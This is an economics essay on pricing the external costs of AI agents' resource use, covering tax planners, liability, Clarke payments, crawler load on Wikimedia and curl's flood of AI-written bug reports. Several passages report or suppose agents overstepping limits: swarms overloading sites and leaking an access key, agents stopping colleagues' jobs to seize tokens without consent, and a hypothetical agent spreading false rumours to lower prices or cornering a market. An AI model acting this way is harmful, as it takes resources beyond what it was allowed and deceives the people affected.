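Two agents might earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Cheating a cooperative partner lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the tax on cheating is 2. After tax, an agent that cheats a cooperative partner earns 2 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. If its partner also cheats, it earns −1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases.

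This formula differs from Pigou's because it subtracts the agent's own gain from the others' loss. The cheated partner lost 3 points, so a Pigouvian charge would be 3. If an action earns an agent 3 points and the others lose 4, the formula sets a tax of 1 and the agent goes ahead, while a Pigouvian charge of 4 would stop it.

Calculating the best possible outcome is impractical in all but the simplest worlds, so Hua and colleagues train a central program, the tax planner, to find useful tax rates directly. At each step the planner observes the whole world, every agent's action and reward, and the taxes saved up so far. It then chooses a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance rate δᵢ for each agent:

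new reward = rᵢ − θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ × (taxes collected from everyone)

Here rᵢ is what the agent earned at that step. If one agent earns 1 point at a tax rate of 60%, it keeps 0.4, and another agent with an allowance rate of 100% receives the other 0.6. The planner's reward is the agents' total earnings before tax, minus a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance over time. The planner learns to tax an action if doing so makes the group better off, without being told which actions are harmful.

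In one test, an agent earned 10 points for leaving a room, but the door opened only if others pulled a lever, and each agent that pulled it lost a point. Ordinary learners failed completely because each waited for another to pull. With the planner, they learned to open the door in a single step, which earns the best possible total of 9 points with two agents and 8 with three. The other test was a game in which apples stop growing unless an agent clears waste from the water, and clearing it earns nothing. Among five agents with the planner, one became a full-time cleaner, two divided their time and two only picked apples. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and passed much of the tax to the cleaner.

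The planner found this division of labour with no description of the harm, which is impressive. But it could see everything, and everyone who could be harmed was an agent whose reward it could read as a number. No such number is available for the owner of a laundry. The tax rate also lies between 0 and 1, so the tax never exceeds what an agent earned at that step, and an agent that ruined the orchard without picking an apple would owe nothing.

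### Cheap actions with disastrous results

A designer can account for a rare accident by charging in advance for the expected harm, which is the probability of the accident times the damage it would do. If one match in 100,000 burns down a $400,000 house, the expected harm is $4 per match, or 400 times the price of a one-cent match. The charge should be far higher in a hayloft and close to zero in a wet field.

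Liability is the usual alternative. If the owner of an agent has to pay for the harm it causes, the owner has a reason to estimate the risk, and probably knows more about it than a regulator does. But nobody can pay more than they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. A power company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only the $100 million. In Shavell's model, people with fewer assets take less care, and those with very few take none.

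The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where people pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Taking the required care removes all liability, so it can be worthwhile even for someone with limited assets. However, a court has to decide how much care is enough, and there is little experience to guide that decision for AI agents.

Insurance can turn the risk into a price that somebody pays beforehand. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm. The law has to require cover because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. The person with $30,000, for example, would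 be spending 70% of the premium on a full policy to cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

Whether insurance makes people more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe their care. If it can, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% saves an insured person $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected payments for someone without insurance. If it can't, the premium stays the same however careless the person is, and the insurer pays for the accident. Shavell finds that it may then be better to require a minimum level of assets instead of insurance, though that rule also shuts out some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks.

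An insurer could inspect an AI agent's permissions and past actions, but would find it much harder to predict how the agent will behave in an untested situation. And if a company with $1 million releases an agent that could do $1 billion of damage, liability exposes the company to a thousandth of the harm.

A charge inside the agent's objective has no such ceiling, because the designer can subtract any amount. But the charge changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent expects it. An agent that learns from experience will not learn to avoid a disaster that never happens in training, so somebody has to supply the disaster's probability.

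The probability of a disaster is very hard to estimate. If an agent completes 10,000 test runs without one, the chance per run could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If a disaster would do $1 billion of harm, the expected harm per run is anywhere from zero to $300,000. Lowering the upper figure to $3 would take a billion runs without a disaster, and even those would reveal little about conditions the tests left out. If the agent makes the estimate itself, it also has a reason to prefer a low one. For the worst outcomes, a flat prohibition seems better than a price, because it requires only a judgement that the action is too dangerous.

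### Measuring harm and finding who caused it

Someone has to assign a money value even to ordinary harm. Muller's estimates use about $10 million per early death, the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency had preferred. Samantaroy (January 2026) reported in *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution’s Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* that the agency would stop publishing money estimates of the deaths and illness that air pollution causes. A designer in the United States who wants such estimates will have to rely more on academic work.

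Governments that want to tax AI for its harms face similar problems. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that utilities already meter the electricity and water that data centres use, but that separating AI from other computing is much harder. A search engine's results may later help to train a model, and it is unclear whether the electricity used to produce them counts as AI use. The choice of what to tax also matters, because a tax on electricity use encourages companies to use less, while a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages them to make their demand predictable. Ohio has a rule of the second kind, which requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

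A government that taxes these harms could charge the company that developed the model, the company that deployed it, or the owner of the data centre. If one state taxes them, they may move the work to another, which could increase the harm if that state burns more coal. Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit some harms, such as lost privacy and discrimination. They also count higher electricity bills for local residents as a harm of AI. Part of that harm is a pecuniary externality, a loss that comes only from a change in prices, and needs to be treated separately from harms such as smoke.

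Harm from an agent's own actions is harder to trace than harm from the electricity it uses. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for a record that links the data an agent read to its decision, its action and the effect, and that logs each time one agent hands work to another. They describe how a poisoned document can lead to a harmful action several steps later. With a good record, an investigator could find the document, but would still have to decide how much should be paid by the person who planted it, the developer whose model relied on it and the laboratory that let the agent act on it.

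A complete record doesn't settle how to count harm that several agents cause together. Suppose two agents send requests to a hospital's server and it crashes, at a cost of $10,000. If the server could have handled either agent alone, each agent's marginal harm is $10,000, because the crash would not have happened without it. Charging each agent that amount gives both a strong reason to hold back, but the charges add up to twice the damage. If either agent alone would have crashed the server, each agent's marginal harm is zero, because removing one changes nothing, and neither has a reason to stop. The measure that Hua and colleagues use avoids that result, because it compares each agent's action with a world in which the others behave well. In that world, one agent's requests are enough to crash the server, so both agents would have to pay.

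## Goods that have no price

The two agents that crashed the hospital's server paid nothing to send their requests. The requests used the hospital's bandwidth and computing time, but the hospital doesn't charge for either, so the requests added nothing to p·z. An agent can use many other things without paying, such as a stranger's attention or a lane on a busy road.

Nobody owns a fish in the open sea until somebody catches it. Suppose ten boats each catch 100 kilograms a day, but with an eleventh boat, each catches only 95. The eleventh boat lands 95 kilograms, but the total catch rises by only 45. The other 50 kilograms would have gone to the first ten boats.

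City roads have an owner, but for a long time it cost too much to stop every driver and collect a toll. London began charging drivers £5 a day in 2003, using cameras that read number plates. A car that delays 1,000 other drivers by two seconds each uses up 33 minutes of their time, worth about $10 at $18 an hour, and where there is no toll, its driver pays nothing for that delay.

People own their attention, but they can't tell whether a message is worth reading until they have read some of it. An agent that emails 1,000 strangers and takes a minute from each uses almost 17 hours of their time. A fee of a few cents per message would be awkward to collect and might deter senders the recipients want to hear from. Many volunteers choose not to charge for their work, but they rarely had software agents in mind when they made that choice.

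The owner of a flat-fee service can exclude people and charges for access, but subscribers pay nothing extra for each use. If the laboratory pays $200 a month for a database, the agent's ten-thousandth search adds nothing to the bill, even if it slows the database for everyone else.

An agent can also avoid paying by taking things without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Those requests put the agents' queries to an FBI crime database, along with one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read. None of this would appear on a meter that records only what the agent's owner pays for.

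Faivre and Cen describe how books and pictures available online can become training data for commercial models without their creators having the usual means to control reuse or charge for it. As with a software licence, the opportunity cost of a copy is close to zero, but the artist may still lose income if the model then competes with them.

### How the charge can make things worse

Suppose a task needs either 10 machine-hours at $40 each or 1,000 requests that are free to send, and each request costs a stranger $1, perhaps because somebody has to read it. An agent charged only for priced goods would pay $400 for the machine time and nothing for the requests, so it sends the requests. This saves $400 of machine time but costs strangers $1,000, a net loss of $600.

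Raising λ, the weight on the charge, doesn't help, because it increases the penalty for renting the machines and adds none for the requests. The charge may be the reason the agent chose the requests. If the requests are slower and earn one point less task reward, an agent with no charge rents the machines. Once λ is above 0.0025 points per dollar, the agent avoids more than a point of penalty by switching to the requests.

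A rough estimate is enough for the designer to prevent this. Any price above 40 cents per request makes the machine-hours the cheaper option, so even an estimate of half the true cost would work. If a request cost strangers 45 cents and the designer entered 35, the agent would choose wrongly, but the mistake would cost people only $50.

### Crawlers

Most requests to a website cost its owner far less than a dollar, but software can send millions of them. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that demand for Wikimedia's volunteer-created content, especially its 144 million images, videos and other files, has grown sharply since early 2024. *Mining the commons* reports a 50% rise in the bandwidth used to download such files.

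Some of these requests cost Wikimedia much more than others. It keeps copies of popular pages close to its readers, but crawlers also fetch rarely read pages, which its central data centre has to supply. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025) reports that bots account for about 35% of page views and 65% of the most expensive traffic. By those figures, a bot's page view generates roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's, so a single price per page would undercharge the crawlers.

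The harm to other people is even greater when a service is overloaded. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, and may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the outage lasted almost four days. At its peak, half of all outside requests to Wikimedia's public database of facts timed out, and six servers gave answers that were more than 20 hours out of date. In those conditions, one more query makes another user's query fail, and the electricity it uses hardly matters.

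The engineers also lost time. They based their first traffic limits on a sample of one request in 128, which missed a scraper. Someone found it in the logs on the last day, but by then the limits had blocked legitimate users.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI caused. In its account of the outage, Wikimedia blames aggressive scrapers but doesn't name a company. The database also ran on software whose developers had abandoned it in 2018.

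### Reports to volunteers

curl is a free program for transferring data, and a small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it. Anyone can send the team a report of a security flaw. AI tools have made it very cheap to write a report that looks convincing, but ITPro quotes Stenberg's complaint that a person still has to spend time on every one, and that the better a bad report looks, the longer it takes to discard.

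LWN describes the deterrents Stenberg tried. A form asking reporters to declare any use of AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough.

Until January 2026, the project also paid rewards for genuine flaws, so a reporter could win money and lost nothing by being wrong. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 reward is worth 50 cents, which may be more than it costs to generate a report. The project said it ended the rewards because they gave people "too strong incentives" to find and invent problems in bad faith, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

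By May the reports were much better, but handling them took more work. Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), said they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and were typically long, detailed and credible. If each report takes three people two hours, and each person's time is worth $100 an hour, a report costs $600 and a year of them costs at least $219,000.

Many of these reports are probably worth more than $600 to curl's users, so stopping them all would be a mistake. But an agent that had to count the $600 as a cost would have a reason to spend $20 of computing time checking a report before sending it.

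### Agents that share a budget

An unpriced resource can also cause problems inside a single organisation. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave AI agents a shared overnight budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. The agents paid nothing for the tokens they used. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had a list of jobs, some much more important than others, and the budget was too small to complete every job. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million.

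The score was the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acts for all the researchers | 64% | 32% |
| Each researcher has an agent, and the agents can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Each researcher has an agent, and the agents can't communicate | 7% | 2% |

Overuse, as in the story of the eleven boats, was only part of the problem. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and a price would not make an idle agent start work. Teams also scored lower when they used tokens on jobs they didn't finish.

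A price might still have helped with priorities. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent acting for everybody. The experiment didn't test prices, but a price per token would do some of the same sorting, because unimportant jobs would not be worth the price of their tokens.

GPT and Qwen models took tokens from colleagues by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the tokens may often have gone to more valuable jobs, but the owners of the stopped jobs got nothing in return. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests an arrangement that would compensate them. If two assistants want the same holiday booking, one can let the other have it in exchange for a payment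 in an agents' currency, and spend that later on something its user cares about more.

Identical agents may also all make the same choice, a problem that a posted price may not solve. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. The agents did not know these capacities, but they had evidence that A was working. When all nine chose A, it completed six jobs and B went unused. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 81% and B otherwise, the two services would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

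If A charged a fee, nine copies of the same model would probably all react the same way. Selling six numbered places on A would work better, because the seventh agent to ask would find them sold out and go to B.

### Ways to estimate a missing price

The most direct method is a survey. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues asked about a thousand American households whether they would vote for a programme to prevent a second such spill if it cost them a one-time tax. Theamount of the tax varied between households, from $10 to $120, so the researchers could estimate how support fell as the cost rose. The median household would pay about $31. Multiplied by about 91 million households, that came to $2.8 billion.

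People surveyed about what they would pay for a good don't have to pay the amount they state, and their answers can be insensitive to how much of the good is at stake. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The implied value of one bird to one household falls from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent between the smallest and largest groups of birds. A survey of software maintainers might similarly produce about the same figure for ten false reports as for a thousand. The figure would also depend on whether the survey asked what they would pay to avoid the reports or what they would accept to read them.

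Economists can use related purchases to value a good that has no price, without asking people hypothetical questions. For example, people pay more for a house where the air is clean. In *Does Air Quality Matter?* (2005), Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone compared American counties that federal law forced to reduce pollution in the 1970s with counties that faced no such requirement. They estimated that the cleaner air added $45 billion to home values.

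Comparing house prices can mislead because the houses also differ in other ways. Polluted cities often have well-paid jobs, so a simple comparison can suggest that people will pay extra for dirty air. Chay and Greenstone used the change in the law to avoid this problem, but designers who want to price the use of a stranger's inbox will rarely find a similar natural experiment. House prices also leave out any harm that buyers don't know about.

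Replacement cost is the cost of supplying the same thing another way. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used free software from scratch would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses this software had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. The result therefore depends on who is assumed to do the replacing. The method also assumes that people would pay for a replacement, when they might prefer to go without.

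For curl, the replacement cost of a maintainer's hour might be the $100 that a security engineer charges. That rate is easy to look up, but a hired engineer would not know the code as well, and the maintainer may not be willing to give up another evening at that rate.

A government can use permits to limit how much of something people may use, and let them trade the permits. Fishing authorities often set a total catch and divide it into shares that boat owners can buy and sell. Singapore auctions ten-year rights to own a car, and in October 2023 the price for larger cars reached 150,001 Singapore dollars, more than many of the cars themselves cost.

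How well a permit's price measures the cost to other people depends on where the government sets the limit. If a government allows twice the catch that a fishery can sustain, permits will be cheap while the fish disappear, and an agent charged that price would treat the fish as plentiful. A permit can also cover something other than the activity that burdens other people. In Singapore, the right to own a car costs the same whether the owner drives at midnight or in the rush hour, so the government charges separately for the busiest roads.

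### Paying per request

The remaining option is to create a market. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing pay-per-crawl in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and a standard code that means "payment required". The crawler can repeat the request and agree to pay, or leave. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site's owner.

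Charging crawlers works only if the website can recognise them. In slides on bot traffic, the Wikimedia Foundation warns that bots are hard to tell apart and that anyone can pretend to be a particular bot. A scraper that passes for a human reader pays nothing, so charging gives developers a reason to disguise their agents, unless the law or the agent's own objective discourages it.

Prices for requests can be very low. When Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023, it charged 24 cents per 1,000 requests. At that price, the agent choosing between machines and requests would still send the requests, and would be right to if a computer answered them and nobody had to read them.

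Even 24 cents may be more than the requests cost other people, because a website's owner sets the price according to what buyers will pay for the content. The developer of Apollo, an app for reading Reddit, calculated that Reddit's new prices would come to about $20 million a year, and closed the app. Using such a price in a resource charge is the same error as entering a software licence at its full $500.

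Wikimedia's position is closer to what the charge needs. It states in its slides that "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not", and it expects those who reuse its content to support its infrastructure according to how much they use. It has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* grants that charging for high-volume traffic looks like common sense, but finds the deals uncomfortably close to enclosure, the process by which landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. This objection would be strong if readers had to pay, but it is weaker if reading remains free and bulk users pay only for the load they put on the servers.

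### Trust and species

Some goods are hard to price by any of these methods. When people lied on curl's form about using AI, they used up some of the trust that later reporters would have relied on. One lie does almost no damage but a thousand may leave no trust at all, so it is hard to price a single lie. The price of checking every report by hand accounts for the extra work but not for the deception, which a maintainer might object to even if the checking were free.

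Putting a price on trust can also change how people behave. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. When six centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were buying the extra time. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. An agent would have no guilt for a price to remove, but if it paid $5 per lie, it would still lie whenever a lie was worth more than $5 to it.

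A species raises a different problem because extinction is a large change. One hectare of a large forest can have a sensible price because the animals in it can move to the next hectare, but the last hectare can't, because its animals have nowhere else to go. In 1997 Robert Costanza and colleagues estimated that the world's ecosystems provide services worth about $33 trillion a year, when world income was about $18 trillion. The economist Michael Toman called the figure "a serious underestimate of infinity". Nobody could have paid that sum, and people who would die without the services would not accept any sum to give them up.

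Many people object to pricing such goods at all. Some respondents refuse to name any amount when a survey asks what a species is worth to them, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that treating such things as goods for sale misunderstands how people value them. Economists usually reply that governments still have to choose what to spend money on. A government that spends $10 million to save a bird species and refuses to spend $1 million on a frog species has compared the two, even if it never stated a price for either.

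In a resource charge, a missing price counts as zero, so a designer who refuses to price a species has to protect it in some other way. A ban on clearing its habitat is simple and probably right. But a ban on any increase in the risk of extinction would stop the agent from switching on a computer, because the power station's emissions raise that risk slightly. For increases that small, even a disputed price is more useful than none.

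## An agent large enough to move prices

When the weather laboratory's agent rented one hour in the market with 60 machine-hours, the $40 price was within 50 cents of what other people lost. A more ambitious forecast might need 30 hours a day, which leaves 30 for everyone else. The x-th most valuable hour is still worth 100 − x dollars to its user, so the price rises to $70, at which the other users want only 30 hours.

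The other users drop their least valuable hours, from the thirty-first to the sixtieth. The best of these was worth almost $70 and the worst $40. The average is $55, so the total loss is 30 × $55 = $1,650. On a graph of the other users' demand, with hours along the bottom and dollars up the side, this is the area under the demand curve between 30 and 60 hours:

∫₃₀⁶⁰ (100 − x) dx = 1,650

The resource charge for 30 hours is $1,200 at the old price of $40, which is $450 too low, and $2,100 at the new price of $70, which is $450 too high. Both charges are wrong because nearly all the displaced hours were worth between $40 and $70.

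Errors of this size can change what the agent does. Suppose the forecast is useless with fewer than 30 hours. An agent charged the old price would run a forecast worth $1,500, even though other people would lose $150 more than that. If the forecast were worth $1,800, an agent charged the new price would give it up, even though running it would leave other people worse off by $150 less than its value.

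The errors shrink when owners can add machines. If the x-th hour in this market costs 10 + x/2 dollars to produce, the agent's 30 hours raise the price only from $40 to $50. Other users give up 10 hours and owners produce 20 more, at an average cost to each group of $45 per hour, so the total loss is $1,350. Multiplying the 30 hours by the old price gives an estimate of $1,200, and using the new price gives $1,500.

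### The Clarke payment

A Clarke payment charges an agent the total value that other people lose because it takes part. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2025), in *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship*, write it as a difference:

Clarke payment = others' welfare without the agent − others' welfare with the agent

The other users get $4,200 of value from 60 hours without the agent and $2,550 from 30 hours with it. The $1,650 difference equals the area under the demand curve because both are the total value of the 30 hours they lose.

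Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes a way to calculate the payment unit by unit, where the charge for each unit is the price that would have cleared the market if the buyer had stopped there. The agent pays about $40.50 for its first hour, $41.50 for its second and $69.50 for its thirtieth, which adds up to $1,650. A large buyer pays less than the market price for every unit except the last.

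The agent's bid affects how many hours it gets, but the charge for each hour depends only on other people's bids. The agent therefore has no reason to misstate what the hours are worth to it.

The drawback of a Clarke payment is that the designer has to know what other users would have paid for each of the 30 hours, which a price list doesn't show. An auctioneer can get this from the bids, but a laboratory that rents machines at a posted rate cannot. The laboratory can approximate the payment by multiplying its hours by the average of the prices before and after its purchase, which gives 30 × $55 = $1,650. The result is exact when demand and supply are straight lines and close when they bend only a little, but it is misleading if the price also moved for some other reason.

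Clarke payments also don't cover what the suppliers charge. William Vickrey, who devised the auction version of the payment in 1961, pointed out that an agency buying from suppliers and selling on these terms would pay out more than it took in (quoted in Ausubel and Milgrom). Here the owners want $2,100 for the agent's hours, but the Clarke payment is $1,650.

Subtracting a cost from an agent's score, however, moves no money, so the laboratory can pay the owners $2,100 and subtract only $1,650. If the forecast is worth $1,800, the agent goes ahead and the laboratory loses $300, while everyone else together gains $450. A laboratory that cares about its own budget would want the agent to count the full $2,100.

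### When prices and Clarke payments agree

*Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms and perfect competition* (Makowski and Ostroy, 1987) shows that under perfect competition, where no trader can move a price, the market price of what an agent buys equals its Clarke payment.

If the machine-hour market were 1,000 times larger, with 60,000 hours and the x-th hour worth 100 − x/1,000 dollars, the agent's 30 hours would raise the price by only 3 cents. Other people would lose $1,200.45. The old price would put that loss at $1,200.00 and the new price at $1,200.90, so either estimate would be off by 45 cents, compared with $450 in the original market.

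When demand and supply are roughly straight lines, the designer can estimate the error in the charge as half the change in price times the quantity bought. If the agent's purchases move a price by 2%, the charge is off by about 1%, which hardly matters compared with the other errors in the price.

Real goods often come in whole units, so several prices can clear the same market. In the "smart market" for internet packets, with room for three packets and bids of 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1 cents, any price between 4 and 5 cents lets exactly three packets through. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti prove in *When Walras meets Vickrey* (2022) that if everyone buys or sells at most one object, each trader's Clarke payment equals the market-clearing price most favourable to that trader. For a buyer that is the lowest such price, so each of the three senders owes 4 cents.

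Now suppose one sender owns both the 9-cent and the 7-cent packets. Without that sender, the packets worth 4 cents and 1 cent would get through, so the Clarke payment is 5 cents. Two places at the lowest market price cost 8 cents. Delacrétaz and colleagues show that, for traders with several objects, the bill at the lowest market-clearing prices is only an upper bound on a buyer's Clarke payment. In their 2025 paper, they trace the difference to two restrictions on ordinary prices, which must be the same for every buyer and for every unit.

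The bound is useful for an impact penalty because any error in a charge at market prices will be an overcharge. But it holds only for prices that already reflect the agent's own demand. A designer who bases the charge on yesterday's price can undercharge a large agent, as the $1,200 figure does.

A trader who brings something to the market can have a negative Clarke payment. In an example from Delacrétaz and colleagues, Leon owns a rare book and William owns a stamp collection. Leon values the book at 5 and the stamps at 7, William values the book at 3 and the stamps at 2, and neither gains anything from having both, so they should swap. The swap gives William a book worth 3 to him instead of stamps worth 2, so Leon receives 1. By the same reasoning, William receives 2. Leon would also receive 1 by trading at the prices that suit him best, where the book costs 1 more than the stamps. For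 William to receive 2, however, the stamps would have to cost 2 more than the book. No single pair of prices gives both traders these amounts, so an outsider would have to put in 3.

### Where the money goes

The laboratory pays the owners $2,100 for its 30 hours. The owners also collect more from the other buyers, because the price has risen for all 60 hours.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
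|---|---|---|---|
| Other users: value of their hours minus rent | $1,800 | $450 | −$1,350 |
| Owners: rent received | $2,400 | $4,200 | +$1,800 |
| Both groups together | $4,200 | $4,650 | +$450 |

The other users lose $450 on the 30 hours they give up, because those hours were worth that much more to them than the old rent. They also pay $30 more for each of the 30 hours they keep, or $900 in total. The $900 comes only from the higher price, so it is a pecuniary externality.

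Economists often ignore pecuniary externalities because one person's loss is another's equal gain. When the rent on machines rises, every extra dollar goes to an owner, and the same machines do the same work. The higher price is also useful, because it leads the users with the least valuable jobs to free up machines for others. And if everyone had to compensate the people harmed by a price change they caused, a family that moved to a popular town would owe money to every other tenant, and a new bakery would owe money to the old one for lowering the price of bread.

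A designer who adds up only the losses can therefore set the charge far too high. Charging the $2,100 bill plus the other users' $1,350 loss would come to more than twice the real loss.

The argument for ignoring these transfers depends on markets working well. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986) that it generally fails when people lack information or cannot insure and borrow freely. The transfer still cancels out, but the change in price also worsens or eases some problem that the market had not solved, and nobody accounts for that effect.

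For example, a start-up has $500 and needs 10 machine-hours to finish a product that would earn $5,000 next year. Banks won't lend to it because they can't tell whether the product works. At $40 an hour, the start-up pays $400 and finishes the product, but at $70 it would need $700, so it closes. The start-up could never bid more than $50 an hour, so the demand curve values its loss at no more than $500, even though the product would have earned $5,000.

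Price falls can do the same kind of damage. A firm that suddenly sells its machines lowers the value of everyone else's. If other owners have used their machines as security for loans, lenders then demand repayment, and those owners have to sell too. A resource charge would not cover any of this damage because the firm is selling machines.

Transfers also matter when the people who pay are poorer than those who receive, because μ is larger for the payers. Higher rents for computing might not often raise this problem, but higher electricity or food bills would.

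### Thirty copies of one agent

The laboratory might replace one agent that rents 30 hours with 30 copies that rent one hour each. If one copy stopped, the other users would get one more hour, worth $69.50 to them. Each copy's Clarke payment is $69.50, so the 30 payments add up to $2,085. The single agent would owe $1,650 for the same hours and the same loss to everyone else.

The separate payments are higher because each copy pays for its hour as if it were the last one taken. If 300 copies each rent a tenth of an hour, their payments total $2,098.50, almost the $2,100 total at the market price. This is Makowski and Ostroy's result again, because each copy is now too small to affect the price noticeably.

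The right figure depends on who is deciding what. If one copy decides whether to run while the other 29 run regardless, running it costs other people $69.50. If the laboratory decides whether to launch all 30, the cost is $1,650. Charging each copy $69.50 separately would total $2,085 and wrongly stop a forecast that is worth $1,800 and needs every copy.

Copies can also underestimate the cost. If all 30 check the price before any of them has rented, each sees $40 and expects its hour to cost other people $40.50, so their estimates total $1,215. Identical copies in the same situation will probably make the same choice, so each should estimate the cost of 30 hours rather than one.

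In other markets, separate payments add up to far less than the joint loss. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio licences. One company would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others would each pay $2 billion for one. Those two win and owe nothing, because if either dropped out, the remaining bidders would still get only $2 billion of value between them, the same as they get now. But if both dropped out, the first company would gain $2 billion.

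A bidder can exploit this by pretending to be two. Suppose the two smaller bidders are really one company, which values a single licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion, so it ought to lose to the company that values the pair at $2 billion. If it registers under two names and bids $2 billion under each, it wins both licences and pays nothing. Registering a second name takes a company some trouble, but an agent that can copy itself could register thousands.

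Ausubel and Milgrom find that this weakness disappears when every bidder treats the items as substitutes, so that losing one makes another more valuable. Interchangeable machine-hours are substitutes, so splitting up only raises the agent's bill. Machines that a hospital needs at the same moment are more like the two licences.

The safest rule is probably to calculate one payment for everything a single owner's agents use. But unrelated buyers could then pay less by posing as one owner. Thirty students renting an hour apiece would each owe $69.50 if they registered separately, but $55 if they registered together.

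### Holding a price down and cornering a market

An agent that knows it can move a price has a reason to buy less. Suppose each of the first 30 hours is worth $70 to the agent. If it rents all 30 at $70, it gains nothing. If it stops at 15, the price is $55, so it pays $825 for hours worth $1,050 and gains $225. It stops early because each further hour would raise the price of all the others.

The other 15 hours go to people who value them at an average of $62.50 each, although each was worth $70 to the agent. This wastes $112.50. A Clarke payment avoids the waste, because renting a sixteenth hour doesn't change the charge for the first fifteen. But this waste is a minor fault in an impact penalty, since the agent takes less and other users keep more.

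Other ways of lowering the price are worse. The agent might spread a rumour that the machines lose data, so that every other user bids $20 less per hour. The market price after the agent's purchase then falls from $70 to $50, so the charge for 30 hours falls from $2,100 to $1,500. A Clarke payment calculated from the new bids falls from $1,650 to $1,050. If the rumour is false, the other users still lose hours that were worth $1,650 to them. A Clarke payment removes the agent's reason to lie in its own bid, but it doesn't stop the agent from manipulating other people's bids.

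An agent could also corner the market by buying enough of the supply to set the price. Suppose it signs contracts for all 60 hours at $40 before the owners notice, then offers 50 of them at $50 and leaves 10 idle. It pays $2,400 and receives $2,500. The other users pay $500 more for the hours they get, and they lose the 10 idle hours, which would have been worth $450 to them.

If the designer measures the agent's resource use by its net spending, the result is −$100, and the charge becomes a reward for cornering the market. The charge has to be based instead on the hours the agent keeps from other people. Here that is 10 hours at $50 each, for a charge of $500, five times the agent's profit. An hour that the agent reserves and leaves idle should count the same as one it uses.

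Corners are hard to maintain because a high price leads people to sell stocks they would otherwise have kept. In 1979 and early 1980, brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt bought so much silver that the price rose from about $6 to nearly $50 an ounce. Households sold their silver tableware to be melted down, and the exchanges restricted further buying. By late March 1980, the price was below $11.

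### Data centres and the price of electricity capacity

PJM runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia. Besides selling electricity by the hour, it holds auctions for capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead and uses a forecast of peak demand to decide how much to buy.

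The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the price of capacity rose from $28.92 to about $325 per megawatt per day. Supply has barely responded. Of the roughly 138,000 megawatts that PJM (2026) bought in the July 2026 auction, only 525 were new or upgraded capacity, according to Power Magazine. In the short run, this market looks much more like the one with 60 fixed hours than the one where owners can add machines.

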